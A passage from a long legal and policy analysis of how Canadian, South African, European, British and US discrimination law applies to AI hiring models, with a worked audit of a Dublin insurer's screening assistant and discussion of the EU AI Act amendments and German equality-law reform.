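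The developer could argue instead that it was removing a bias learned from old texts, which Weerts and colleagues would call prevention. That argument supports closing the gap, but not going three points past zero. A rejected white or male applicant in Europe could therefore have a claim of direct discrimination, as Mr James did in the swimming pool case.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

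The Model Spec is a document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Uphold fairness" among the headings of the February 2025 version. Under that heading, OpenAI told models to treat similar cases similarly and avoid favouritism, while considering relevant context, which is mainly the formal view of equality.

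On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care is the closest of these to equality, which is not on the list. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care means attending to "the circumstances of those affected". That wording allows a substantive view of equality, because people's circumstances include the disadvantages they already face, but it doesn't specify whether a model should act on those disadvantages when it ranks applicants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Discrimination law consists largely of difficult cases, and Mowshowitz complained that many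 of the new examples have obvious answers and give no help with such cases.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, is more specific about discrimination. It says that, whatever a deployer instructs, Claude should by default never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users", and gives "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics" as an example. Which discrimination is illegal depends on the applicable law. The same preference for a group might be a lawful remedy in South Africa and direct discrimination in Germany, so the rule implies no conception of equality of its own.

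The word "users" also matters because an employer who has Claude screen CVs is using the model, and the applicants usually are not. The applicants have to rely on more general provisions, under which Claude should consider the interests of people outside the conversation and avoid significant harm to them. Anthropic also lists values for Claude to weigh when a request could do harm, including "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals", which sounds like formal equality, and "Protection of vulnerable groups", which sounds like substantive equality. The list is unranked, so Claude has to decide between them case by case.

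Indirect discrimination is harder to fit into Anthropic's guidance for Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a deployer's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, but to extend less trust as the potential harm grows. An instruction to mark down part-time work would probably seem reasonable to a new employee. Under *Bilka* and *CHEZ*, however, a company whose practice disadvantages a protected group must prove its reason and show that no less harmful option would work. In a more promising passage, Anthropic asks Claude to judge a risky request by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. Anthropic's examples concern misuse, but the same exercise with 1,000 applicants would reveal effects on groups that a single CV cannot show.

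### Group-blindness as a default

Gao and colleagues make the case for ignoring protected grounds when they write that a screener that systematically favours any group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Their results add a practical argument, because models that differentiated without instructions did so by different amounts and, across model generations, in opposite directions. An applicant's chances would therefore depend on which model the employer bought, without anyone having decided that the difference served a purpose. A model also cannot answer MacKinnon's question about hierarchy from one CV, whereas anyone can test whether it follows a group-blind rule by changing the name on the CV.

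Wang and colleagues agree that differentiating in the wrong situation is unfair and can make group differences look fixed and natural. But they think researchers prefer group-blind tests partly because such tests are convenient and let researchers ignore history. If a model ignores past discrimination, people can more easily attribute today's gaps to innate differences. They note that medical models that disregard race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities in the data. They cite the philosopher John Rawls for guidance on when to differentiate. He held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged most.

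The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. The hiring results don't suggest that a model should refuse to say which groups are under-represented, or treat a slur and a mild insult as equally harmful. Nor did Wang and colleagues show that a model can be trusted to decide by itself which applicants deserve a preference. Group-blindness is a sensible default for scoring or selecting individuals, though an employer with a lawful remedial plan can override it. It is a poor default for giving information, and it is useless for detecting discrimination.

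Even in hiring, the default of treating groups alike needs an exception for accommodation. An assistant that offers every applicant the same telephone interview is group-blind, but it excludes a deaf applicant.

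## Where the legal tests agree and where they differ

An employer can legally have a model favour a disadvantaged group much more easily in Toronto than in Berlin, and would probably break the law by doing so in New York. The legal tests still have much in common. For Canada and South Africa, the table gives the constitutional tests, which differ in places from those in the statutes that govern private companies.

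| System | Trigger for a finding | Statistical threshold | Need to show a cause | Role of existing disadvantage | Justification required | Room for remedial differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A distinction on a protected ground, open or in effect, that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens disadvantage | None | The rule must contribute to the effect, but the claimant need not explain why the group does worse | Part of the test, at step two | A pressing aim and proportionate means | Wide: a programme for a disadvantaged group is not discrimination |
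| South Africa | Unfair discrimination, open or in effect, on a listed or similar ground | None | The effect must come from the rule | A main factor in judging unfairness | On a listed ground, the defender must prove fairness | Wide: part of equality if the measure meets three conditions |
| European Union | Worse treatment on a protected ground, or a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage | None | Facts that raise a presumption are enough | Not in the definition | For a neutral rule, a legitimate aim and suitable, necessary means; for direct discrimination, a specific exception | Limited: an exception with conditions |
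| United Kingdom | As in the EU, but the claimant must also suffer the group's disadvantage | None | The rule must cause the disadvantage, but the reason can remain unknown | Not in the definition, though employers may favour disabled people | As in the EU | Limited: mainly training, encouragement and tie-breaks |
| European Court of Human Rights | Different treatment of similar cases, identical treatment of significantly different ones, or a disproportionate effect, without good reason | None | Reliable figures can be enough; the state must then show causes unrelated to the ground | Not a separate step, but it can make the court stricter | An objective and reasonable one; very weighty reasons for sex or race | Allowed if justified, and sometimes required |

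### What the five systems share

In all five systems, a rule can be discriminatory even if nobody intended it to disadvantage a group, so a company can't defend its model by showing that the developers meant well. Nor can it rely on keeping the gap between groups below a safe threshold, because no court has set one. Strong statistics can be enough by themselves, but a claimant can also win without any. The European Court of Human Rights held this in *D.H.*, and the Supreme Court of Canada quoted the passage with approval in *Fraser*. An audit that finds no measurable gap therefore doesn't rule out a claim, particularly if the affected group is too small to measure.

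Once the claimant has presented enough evidence, whoever uses the rule has to defend it. The European Union's directive on racial and ethnic origin also lets member states adopt rules of evidence that are even more favourable to claimants. The main exception to this shift in the burden of proof is in South Africa, where a claimant who relies on a ground the law does not list must prove unfairness.

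Some of this agreement exists because courts borrow from each other. Canada's Supreme Court relied on *Essop* in *Fraser*, and India's Supreme Court later relied on *Fraser*. The agreement therefore supports the shared approach less strongly than five independent conclusions would, although the approach has worked in disputes as different as police pensions and school placements.

### Whose disadvantage counts

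Suppose a hiring model for office jobs marks down applicants with speeding convictions, which more men than women have. In the UK, a rejected man could claim indirect sex discrimination, and the employer would have to justify penalising speeding convictions for office work. If a Canadian ministry used the model, he would also have to show that the penalty worsened a disadvantage men already suffer, which would be difficult. A South African court would presume the discrimination unfair because sex is a listed ground, but the employer could cite men's position in society to try to rebut that presumption.

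The extra Canadian requirement applies only under the Charter, which binds only governments. For the human rights statutes, which also cover private employers, the Supreme Court of Canada set out a simpler test in *Moore* (2012), a case about a dyslexic boy's schooling. The claimant must have a protected characteristic and have suffered an adverse effect, and the characteristic must have been a factor in that effect. The Canadian and European tests for private companies are therefore more similar than the table suggests.

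A related disagreement is whether protection should be symmetrical, so that men and women, or Black and white applicants, can challenge the same treatment on the same terms. Sargeant and Magnusson quote a British judgment that the law on direct discrimination "allows only carefully defined distinctions and otherwise expects symmetry". Disability is one of those distinctions, since it is not discrimination against anyone else for an employer to favour disabled people.

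South African and Canadian judges give more weight to a group's history, but they do not exclude advantaged groups from protection. In *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998), South Africa's Constitutional Court found unfair discrimination against white residents because the city took legal action over unpaid bills only in the formerly white suburbs. The court accepted the flat rates the city charged in two Black townships while it installed meters there.

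The systems also disagree about whether a remedial measure needs to be justified, as the wording of their statutes shows. Under the EU directive, equal treatment "shall not prevent any Member State from" adopting measures against disadvantage. This permission applies to governments, so a company needs a national law that allows its measure. Under section 16 of the *Canadian Human Rights Act* (1985, published by the Department of Justice Canada), it is "not a discriminatory practice for a person to adopt" a special programme to reduce a group's disadvantage, so an employer can rely on the section directly.

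### Duties on the state and duties on companies

Several of the most demanding judgments bind only the state. *Fraser*, *Kanyinda* and *Thlimmenos* concerned legislation or government decisions, and *Bridges* and *Ewert* require only public bodies to test their tools. Nobody can sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights, so a worker whose private employer discriminates can complain there only that the state failed to protect her, and normally only after losing in the national courts.

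Most organisations that deploy models are private, so they mainly have to comply with statutes. The EU directive covers "both the public and private sectors", and the UK's Equality Act applies to a supermarket's recruitment as it did to the Home Office's promotions. In Canada, which statute applies depends on the industry. The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Levelling the field*, a guide for employers, lists banks, broadcasters and airlines among the employers the federal Act covers. Provincial codes cover most others. South Africa's Constitution binds private persons, but claimants normally sue under the statutes Parliament passed to implement it.

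The difference also affects which characteristics the law protects. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if a customer's address included a letter, such as 4A. A court applying an open list of grounds, like that in the European Convention, could consider whether to protect such a group. Statutes that bind companies usually have closed lists, such as the UK's nine characteristics and the thirteen grounds in Canada's federal Act. Under a closed list, the customer would have to show that the surcharge disadvantaged a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. South Africa's statutes, however, leave room for unlisted grounds.

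This gap matters more for models than for written rules. As Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, an algorithm can sort people into groups that match no protected ground, and under a closed list those people have no claim, however arbitrary the result.

The state's duties can still affect a private developer that sells to a public body, because the public body can require in the contract that the developer allow the tool to be tested.

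### Two equal candidates

Suppose a private software company has 200 engineers, 40 of whom are women. The company has set its hiring model to break ties in favour of women, and the model gives a woman and a man the same score for one vacancy.

In Canada, the company could probably adopt this rule as a special programme. According to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, an employer under the federal Act does not need approval in advance, but must be able to show a genuine intention to reduce an identified disadvantage. Canadian employers can go further than breaking ties. The Public Service Alliance of Canada, a trade union, advertised a post open only to "a qualified woman". It relied on a workforce analysis and an equity plan, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Ontario's human rights tribunal dismissed a male lawyer's complaint about the posting in 2024, as reported in HR Reporter's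 *Job posting for ‘qualified woman’ not discriminatory*.

South Africa's Employment Equity Act also protects affirmative action consistent with its purposes. The company would need a plan, and after *Barnard* it would have to apply that plan rationally and not treat its targets as quotas. An instruction that mentions only sex would be incomplete, because the Act's beneficiaries include Black people, women and people with disabilities. If a white woman tied with a Black man, the model would need the plan's figures for that job level to determine whose group was less represented.

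In the EU, the company would need a national law that permits the preference. An automatic tie-break would also lack the saving clause that made the rule in *Marschall* lawful.

EU law goes further and requires the preference for some appointments to company boards. A 2022 directive (on EUR-Lex) covers listed companies except small and medium-sized ones. Each country chooses a target of 40 per cent for the under-represented sex among non-executive directors, or 33 per cent among all directors. A company below the target must prefer an equally qualified candidate of that sex unless exceptional reasons favour the other candidate. Countries with equally effective measures may suspend this rule. Under the 40 per cent target, a company with ten non-executive directors must apply the preference until four of them are women. In 2024, women held 17 per cent of board seats at the largest listed companies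 in countries that had taken no action, according to EU Reporter's *Gender equality* (2025), so the duty could affect many appointments.

British law sets a different limit. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer an equally qualified woman if it reasonably thinks that women are disadvantaged or under-represented and the preference is proportionate, but the employer must not have a policy of favouring women in recruitment. A standing instruction to a model to favour women in ties looks very much like such a policy, so it could be unlawful even if a manager considering each tie separately would have chosen the same people.

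The rejected man could complain to the European Court of Human Rights only against his state, and the court gives states some freedom to correct existing inequalities. In *Stec v United Kingdom* (2006), it accepted benefit rules based on the different pension ages for men and women, because the difference had originally compensated for women's weaker economic position. The same pension ages made Eastleigh's free swimming directly discriminatory under British law.

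In the United States, he would have a strong claim. The federal employment statute protects men and women alike, and in *Ames* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made members of majority groups meet a higher standard of proof. When a New Jersey school board had to dismiss one of two equally qualified teachers, it kept the Black teacher for the sake of diversity. A US appeals court ruled for the white teacher in 1996. Two Supreme Court judgments, from 1979 and 1987, accept temporary plans to correct a marked imbalance in a workforce, but a company that relied on them today would be taking a considerable risk.

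### One model for every country

An employer rarely faces contradictory requirements under these laws for the same appointment, because a single country's law usually governs it. The boards directive, for instance, applies the law of the country where the company has its registered office. The differences are mainly a problem for developers, which may supply the same model to customers in all these places.

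A better default than training the model to break ties is for it to report the tie and leave the choice to a person who knows the local law. An employer with a lawful plan could then instruct the model differently. Training the model to ignore sex and race when it breaks ties would be safest in the United States and usually lawful elsewhere, because most remedial measures are voluntary, but it would put some European companies in breach of the boards rule and override a South African employer's equity plan. Training it to favour disadvantaged candidates would be worse, because an American or British customer might not notice the preference or be able to remove it.

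Sargeant and Magnusson warn that models designed for American rules may breach British ones. Suppose an employer's model accepts 40 per cent of 5,000 men and 34 per cent of 5,000 women. The women's rate is 85 per cent of the men's, which satisfies the American four-fifths rule, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A British claimant could use the gap to make the employer justify the model. An American claimant could try the same, since the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

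A developer also can't run the same audit everywhere. Under the *Canadian Human Rights Act*, collecting information about protected grounds for a special programme is not discriminatory, while EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. A Toronto employer might therefore find a gap that a Paris employer using the same model could not measure. Because applicants in the two cities differ, the Toronto result would not prove that Paris had the same problem, but it would give the Paris employer a reason to investigate.

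The model also needs information about which country's law applies, and a conversation may not include it. A recruiter in Dublin may be filling a post in Johannesburg, and the applicants may have addresses in a third country. The deployer therefore has to specify which country's law governs the job and any remedial plan it has adopted there.

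## Writing and auditing requirements for a hiring assistant

An insurer in Dublin wants a language model to rank applications for claims handler jobs so that its recruiters can interview the top-ranked applicants. It buys the assistant from a software developer. Irish law, which must comply with the EU directives, governs the jobs. The insurer, its figures and the thresholds are invented, but each clause of this draft specification is based on a legal test from the cases.

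1. Reasons. The assistant must not rank anyone higher or lower because of a protected ground, whether the application states it or the assistant infers it. This is the rule against direct discrimination. The only exceptions are in clauses 3 and 5.
2. Proxies. The assistant may use only the criteria on the insurer's written list. The insurer must investigate any criterion that seems to disadvantage a protected group, and remove it unless it passes the five steps in *CHEZ*. This is the rule against indirect discrimination.
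3. Accommodation. The assistant must pass every request for a different form of assessment to a recruiter, and must not lower anyone's rank for asking. EU law requires employers to accommodate disabled people, and *Meiorin* applies a similar duty in Canada.
4. Referral. If anyone disputes that a criterion is justified, the assistant must send the dispute to a named manager, with a record of how the criterion affected the ranking. The burden of justification is on the employer, and a model cannot carry it.
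5. Remedy. The assistant must not favour a disadvantaged group unless the insurer has lawfully adopted a programme and entered its terms, including the jobs it covers, the size of the preference, its end date and who can override it. *Kalanke* and *Marschall* set the limits here. A South African employer would apply *Van Heerden*.

### The audit criteria

| Clause | Data | Measure | What triggers an investigation | Who must explain | Adequate answer | Where it can be tested |
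|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 3,000 pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of a protected ground | Share of pairs with different results, minus the share when the same application goes in twice | More than 2 percentage points, or a significant average shift against one group | Developer | Proof that something else caused the difference; a business reason is not enough | Model alone |
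| Proxies | A year of real results by group | Ratio of shortlisting rates; each group's share of the people a criterion penalises | A significant ratio below 0.9; a share 10 points above the group's share of applicants; or any gap in the same direction for 12 months running | Insurer, using reruns from the developer | Evidence that the criterion predicts good work and that nothing less harmful would do | Deployment only |
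| Accommodation | 300 invented requests, and the log of real ones | Share that reach a recruiter; change in rank after asking | One missed request, one lowered rank or one refusal | Developer for a missed request or lowered rank; insurer for a refusal | For a refusal, a burden the law counts as disproportionate | Recognising requests: model alone. Answering them: deployment only |
| Referral | Invented disputes, and the log of real ones | Share that reach the manager; share of reviews that change something | A dispute that never arrives, or 50 reviews with no change | Insurer | A written decision that applies the five steps | Human judgment |
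| Remedy | Pairs run with and without a programme | Size of the preference | Any preference without a programme, or a larger one than its terms allow | Insurer; developer if there is no programme | A legal basis, and figures showing under-representation | Size: model alone. Lawfulness: human judgment |

The reasons clause compares changed applications with unchanged resubmissions because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If 4 per cent of applications get a new result when resubmitted unchanged, and 7 per cent do when the name is changed, the name accounts for about three percentage points. The developer can run this test before release, but should use the insurer's real advert and instructions, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps in realistic settings that did not appear with a bare prompt.

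A language model can also respond to features outside the list of criteria. A tester can check for this by editing one of them, such as the hobbies or layout of a CV, which should not change the score.

The other numbers are also choices. A ratio of 0.9 is stricter than the American four-fifths rule. If the assistant forwards all 300 invented requests for accommodation, its true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. If the manager reviews fifty of the assistant's rankings without changing any, that is a reason to read the files, though it does not prove that the manager is rubber-stamping them.

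### From result to decision

In its first year the assistant ranks 6,000 applicants, 4,000 under 45 and 2,000 aged 45 or older. Recruiters interview the top 1,100, who include 20 per cent of the younger applicants and 15 per cent of the older ones, a ratio of 0.75. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only two or three times in a million. The result triggers an investigation, and the insurer has to explain it.

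The developer had already run a paired test on age and found no difference. But that test changed only the date of birth, and the year the applicant left school was still on the CV. The developer now reruns the year's applications without the school-leaving year, then reruns them again after also removing the points the assistant gives for a professional certificate less than five years old.

| Ranking | Under 45 shortlisted | 45 or older shortlisted | Ratio |
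|---|---|---|---|
| As used | 800 (20.0%) | 300 (15.0%) | 0.75 |
| Without the school-leaving year | 780 (19.5%) | 320 (16.0%) | 0.82 |
| Without the school-leaving year or the certificate | 744 (18.6%) | 356 (17.8%) | 0.96 |

The school-leaving year was not on the insurer's list. Most people leave school at about the same age, so the year shows roughly when they were born, and using it probably also breaches the reasons clause. The insurer removes it without looking for a justification.

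The certificate was on the list. The insurer asks for it because the rules on claims changed two years ago and it wants staff who know the new ones. 1,500 older applicants and 1,800 younger ones have no recent certificate. Older people are a third of applicants but 45 per cent of those the criterion penalises, so the insurer has to go through the five steps.

The aim is legitimate, and staff make mistakes under the new rules. The certificate is suitable, because new staff with one made mistakes in 4 per cent of their files, compared with 7 per cent for the 90 without. But the criterion fails the necessity test, because half of those 90 had taken the insurer's own two-week course, and they also made mistakes in 4 per cent of their files. The course costs €600 a person, or about €36,000 a year for 60 new staff.

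This evidence has weaknesses. Forty-five people is a small group, and managers may have sent their most promising recruits on the course. People hired without a certificate may have had other strengths that made up for not having one. But the insurer has to prove that it needs the certificate, and these figures don't prove that. The manager therefore drops the criterion, gives the course to every recruit without a certificate, and schedules another comparison of mistakes for a year later.

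The remaining gap of 0.8 points is small enough to arise often by chance. The reruns also show who lost out, which the Home Office could not work out in *Essop*. At least 56 older applicants would have had an interview without the two features. The insurer offers an interview to everyone the features kept off the shortlist, whatever their age, because favouring older applicants would require a programme under the remedy clause.

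### The EU AI Act on bias testing

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Its *Article 10*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to examine the training and testing data for these systems for possible biases, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not specify a fairness measure or a threshold.

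This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone it. The rules for hiring systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Equality law already applies, so the Dublin insurer must be able to justify its criteria now.

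The amendments also changed what data an auditor may use. The insurer could test for age discrimination because applicants had given their dates of birth, and neither age nor sex is among the "special categories" of data that EU law protects most strictly, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Until July, the Act let only developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this to companies that deploy high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that scoring tools for public permits can shut groups out of services. A dating app such as Breeze can now rely on the article, as can the Paris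 employer, who previously could not measure what a Toronto employer could.

The permission is narrow. The processing must be "strictly necessary", a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep, as the National Law Review reported in January 2026. The company must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse, and protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation;
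- control and document who has access;
- keep other parties from receiving or seeing the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier;
- record why it needed the data.

The condition on synthetic data fits the draft specification well. The paired tests use invented applications, so they don't require data on anyone's real ethnic origin, but the proxies clause does because it relies on real results.

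The ban on sharing is a bigger problem. A developer may want to combine results from many employers to detect gaps for small minorities, but under Article 4a the employers could not send the developer each applicant's ethnic origin. They could probably send counts, such as how many people from each group the assistant shortlisted, if the groups are large enough that nobody can identify an individual. The article also gives employers no way to obtain the data, and applicants can decline to state their ethnic origin.

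Article 4a permits deployers, and developers of systems that are not high-risk, to test for bias but does not require them to. The amended Article 77 may do more to expose bias. It lets equality bodies ask the authority that supervises an AI system for documentation the Act requires, and the authority must get it from the developer or deployer if necessary. A body like the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could use this power to see a company's own test results, which Ewert never had.

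Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. Calling the amendments cosmetic is too harsh where bias testing is concerned, since Article 4a lets employers do something that data protection law had made very difficult. But as Kgomosotho (2025) points out in *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, the Act addresses discrimination mainly through technical requirements and procedures, so it can only support equality law, and it pays too little attention to proxies. The amendments did not change this. A developer could examine its data as Article 10 requires and still sell the insurer an assistant that rewards recent certificates, because the article does not settle whether the insurer needs them.

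### Impact assessments

An organisation can also examine a system's effects before buying it. In 2024, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published a human rights impact assessment for AI, a voluntary questionnaire based on Canadian human rights law. The organisation first describes the system's purpose and risks, then assesses whether the system treats groups differently, whether the law permits that, and whether the system allows for accommodation. The second part covers how to respond to the findings, including through consultation, disclosure and repeated testing.

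The Ontario questionnaire is the closest of the available tools to the draft specification, because it follows the order of a discrimination case and separately addresses accommodation, which Article 10 of the AI Act does not mention. The questionnaire's weakness is that the organisation assesses itself. The insurer could have answered every question honestly before its first year without noticing the school-leaving date.

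The Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, HUDERIA, is broader and covers discrimination as one subject within human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Rechtsbescherming tegen algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, Xenidis's December 2025 report for the Council of Europe, deals with discrimination directly. It recommends testing before, during and after deployment, and involving equality bodies and civil society groups. Xenidis also warns that a developer's choice of fairness measure and threshold can itself introduce bias, and argues that with the expense of doing all this properly, an AI system might cost an organisation more than it saves. A buyer should therefore include the price of audits when comparing an assistant with human recruiters.

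Outsiders can take part only if they know what a system does. In France, civil society groups asked for the code of a risk-scoring system used on people who claim family benefits. According to Xenidis, the benefits agency released parts of the code for earlier models, but not for the one in use. The draft specification should therefore give outside testers access to the current version of the hiring assistant.

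The AI Act requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers, to assess effects on fundamental rights. A private insurer hiring staff does not have to do this assessment. Neither the Act nor the Ontario questionnaire specifies how large a gap is acceptable.

### What Germany's reform leaves out

Germany is revising its twenty-year-old General Equal Treatment Act. Among other changes, the government's bill in the Bundestag would extend the deadline for claiming compensation from two months to four. The Bundestag's *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about the bill at a committee hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, concludes that the bill only partly achieves its aims of better protection, stronger enforcement and clearer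 law.

Much of the criticism of the draft concerns algorithms. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, object that it ignores algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face recognition software did not recognise him. A Bundestag motion also calls on legislators to respond to the new risks of indirect discrimination from AI.

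Two associations had made detailed proposals in April, in comments on an earlier draft from the ministries. One of them, the civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, proposed in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026) that developers and users of such systems should have to disclose how the systems work, and that recognised associations should be able to sue without an individual victim. It also proposed a longer, open list of protected grounds, so that a company cannot evade the law by replacing age with the date someone left school.

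The current German statute offers a way to challenge algorithmic discrimination, although the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte writes that it offers none. The statute implements the EU directives, whose definition of indirect discrimination covers any neutral criterion, and the Dutch institute applied similar law to Facebook's algorithm. A court could already treat the use of a school-leaving date as age discrimination, so that case does not require a longer list of protected grounds. Rejected applicants lack evidence, and the proposals on disclosure and lawsuits by associations would help with that. Extending the deadline by two months would help less, because an applicant might learn of a pattern only from a yearly audit and could miss even the longer deadline if it ran from her rejection. The organisation asks for three years, or at least one.

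*Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), from the Deutscher Juristinnenbund, an association of women lawyers, proposes the most radical change. Merely using an algorithmic decision system would shift the burden of proof to the employer, because applicants cannot see how it reaches decisions. Employers would have a strong reason to keep the records that the draft specification requires. But the rule would treat a well-tested assistant and an untested one alike at the start of a case. A better rule might shift the burden only if the employer cannot produce a recent audit.

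The Deutscher Juristinnenbund also wants to add "statistical relationships" to the protected grounds. Taken literally, that would cover every prediction a model makes, including the useful ones. It is easier to apply the association's proposals to name automated systems in the definition of indirect discrimination and to treat a refusal of reasonable accommodation as discrimination. The accommodation clause already follows the second proposal.

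### "Nobody can build to a standard like this"

Developers can object that, under open standards, they can never know whether a product is lawful. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) acknowledges that the ban on indirect discrimination provides no "black-and-white rule".

The draft specification limits that uncertainty but can't remove it. The insurer knows in advance which result will start an investigation, who has to answer and what evidence will count. It still doesn't know whether a court would accept its evidence on the certificate. Employers already face the same uncertainty when they choose a fitness test or a promotion exam.

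The objection is stronger for the developer, which may sell the assistant to hundreds of employers and can't know whether each one needs recent certificates. The developer should therefore promise only what it controls, that the assistant ignores protected grounds, recognises requests for accommodation, and adds no preference of its own, while employers are responsible for their criteria. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues for rules that differ by sector, which could reduce the uncertainty further. A regulator could publish, for recruitment alone, what evidence it accepts that a criterion predicts good work.

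Technical standards will give developers limited help. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. A developer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. That presumption does not cover equality law, so a rejected applicant could still sue the employer.

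### "Companies will aim for the threshold"

Publishing a threshold of 0.9 encourages companies to reach 0.9 and stop there. The Dublin insurer could have done so without changing its criteria. It needed 342 older applicants on the shortlist and had 300, so it could have moved up the 42 who had narrowly missed a place. The ratio would then have met the threshold, but the assistant would still have penalised everyone without a recent certificate.

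The other clauses make this harder. If the assistant moved applicants up because of their age, a paired test that changed every sign of age would show it, and no programme would permit it. If recruiters moved them up by hand, the shortlist would no longer match the assistant's ranking. The proxies clause also requires a count of whom each criterion penalises, and that figure would still be 45 per cent.

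A company could also divide its data into samples so small that no gap is statistically significant. With about 500 applicants a month, a gap of five points usually wouldn't be significant, so a gap in the same direction for twelve months running also triggers an investigation. If age made no difference, the chance of older applicants doing worse in all twelve months would be only about 1 in 4,000.

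The insurer could still game the audit, for example by interviewing more older people and then rejecting them, so an auditor should follow each group through to job offers. It makes more sense to publish the thresholds and keep the test applications secret, with new ones for each audit. Honest employers need to know what to measure, and applicants need to know when they can ask for an explanation. A company also gains less from meeting a threshold if it is used only to decide when to investigate, not to prove compliance, so the specification should say that a ratio above 0.9 is no defence to a complaint.

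### A chatbot with no shortlist

A general chatbot answers questions for millions of people but usually doesn't select anyone, so there is no selection rate to compare. The five clauses differ in how well they apply to such a chatbot.

The reasons clause still applies if testers compare the quality of the help instead of the result. Suppose they send 1,000 pairs of requests for advice on negotiating a starting salary, each pair identical except for the user's name. If the chatbot suggests asking for €52,000 on average when the name is a man's and €50,500 when it is a woman's, the developer has to explain the difference. The test must leave out questions where the protected ground should change the answer. For example, a pregnant user who asks about her rights at work needs different advice from a man.

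Only part of the proxies clause applies to the chatbot. Testers can't use ratios or lists of job criteria, but they can check for worse service, as in *Eldridge*, by asking the same questions in several languages and dialects and counting the mistakes. This would show how well the chatbot handles each dialect, but not how many of its users write in one or how the mistakes affect them.

Accommodation is easier for a chatbot than for a recruiter, who has to arrange a different interview. The chatbot can usually provide plain language or describe an image itself, and testers can check this by testing the model alone.

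Referral mostly doesn't work for a chatbot, because no manager is responsible for the criterion that a user wants to dispute. The chatbot can still help a user who suspects that an employer's rule is discriminatory, for example by explaining that the employer may have to justify the rule and by naming the local equality body. Only the first half of the remedy clause applies, so the chatbot should add no preference of its own, since it has no programme to apply.

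When a manager pastes in ten CVs and asks for the best three, the chatbot is ranking applicants and all five clauses matter again, but there is no list of criteria, no log and nobody to receive disputes. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes over the developer's duties for that use. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the original developer to help, for instance by giving access for testing, but exempts a developer that has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

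A chatbot developer could therefore use a sentence in its terms of use to escape the duty to help, even while the chatbot kept ranking CVs for anyone who asked. If the developer forbids that use, the chatbot should be required to decline to rank applicants. If the developer permits it, the chatbot should ask what the job requires before it ranks anyone, explain each applicant's ranking, and leave the choice to the manager.
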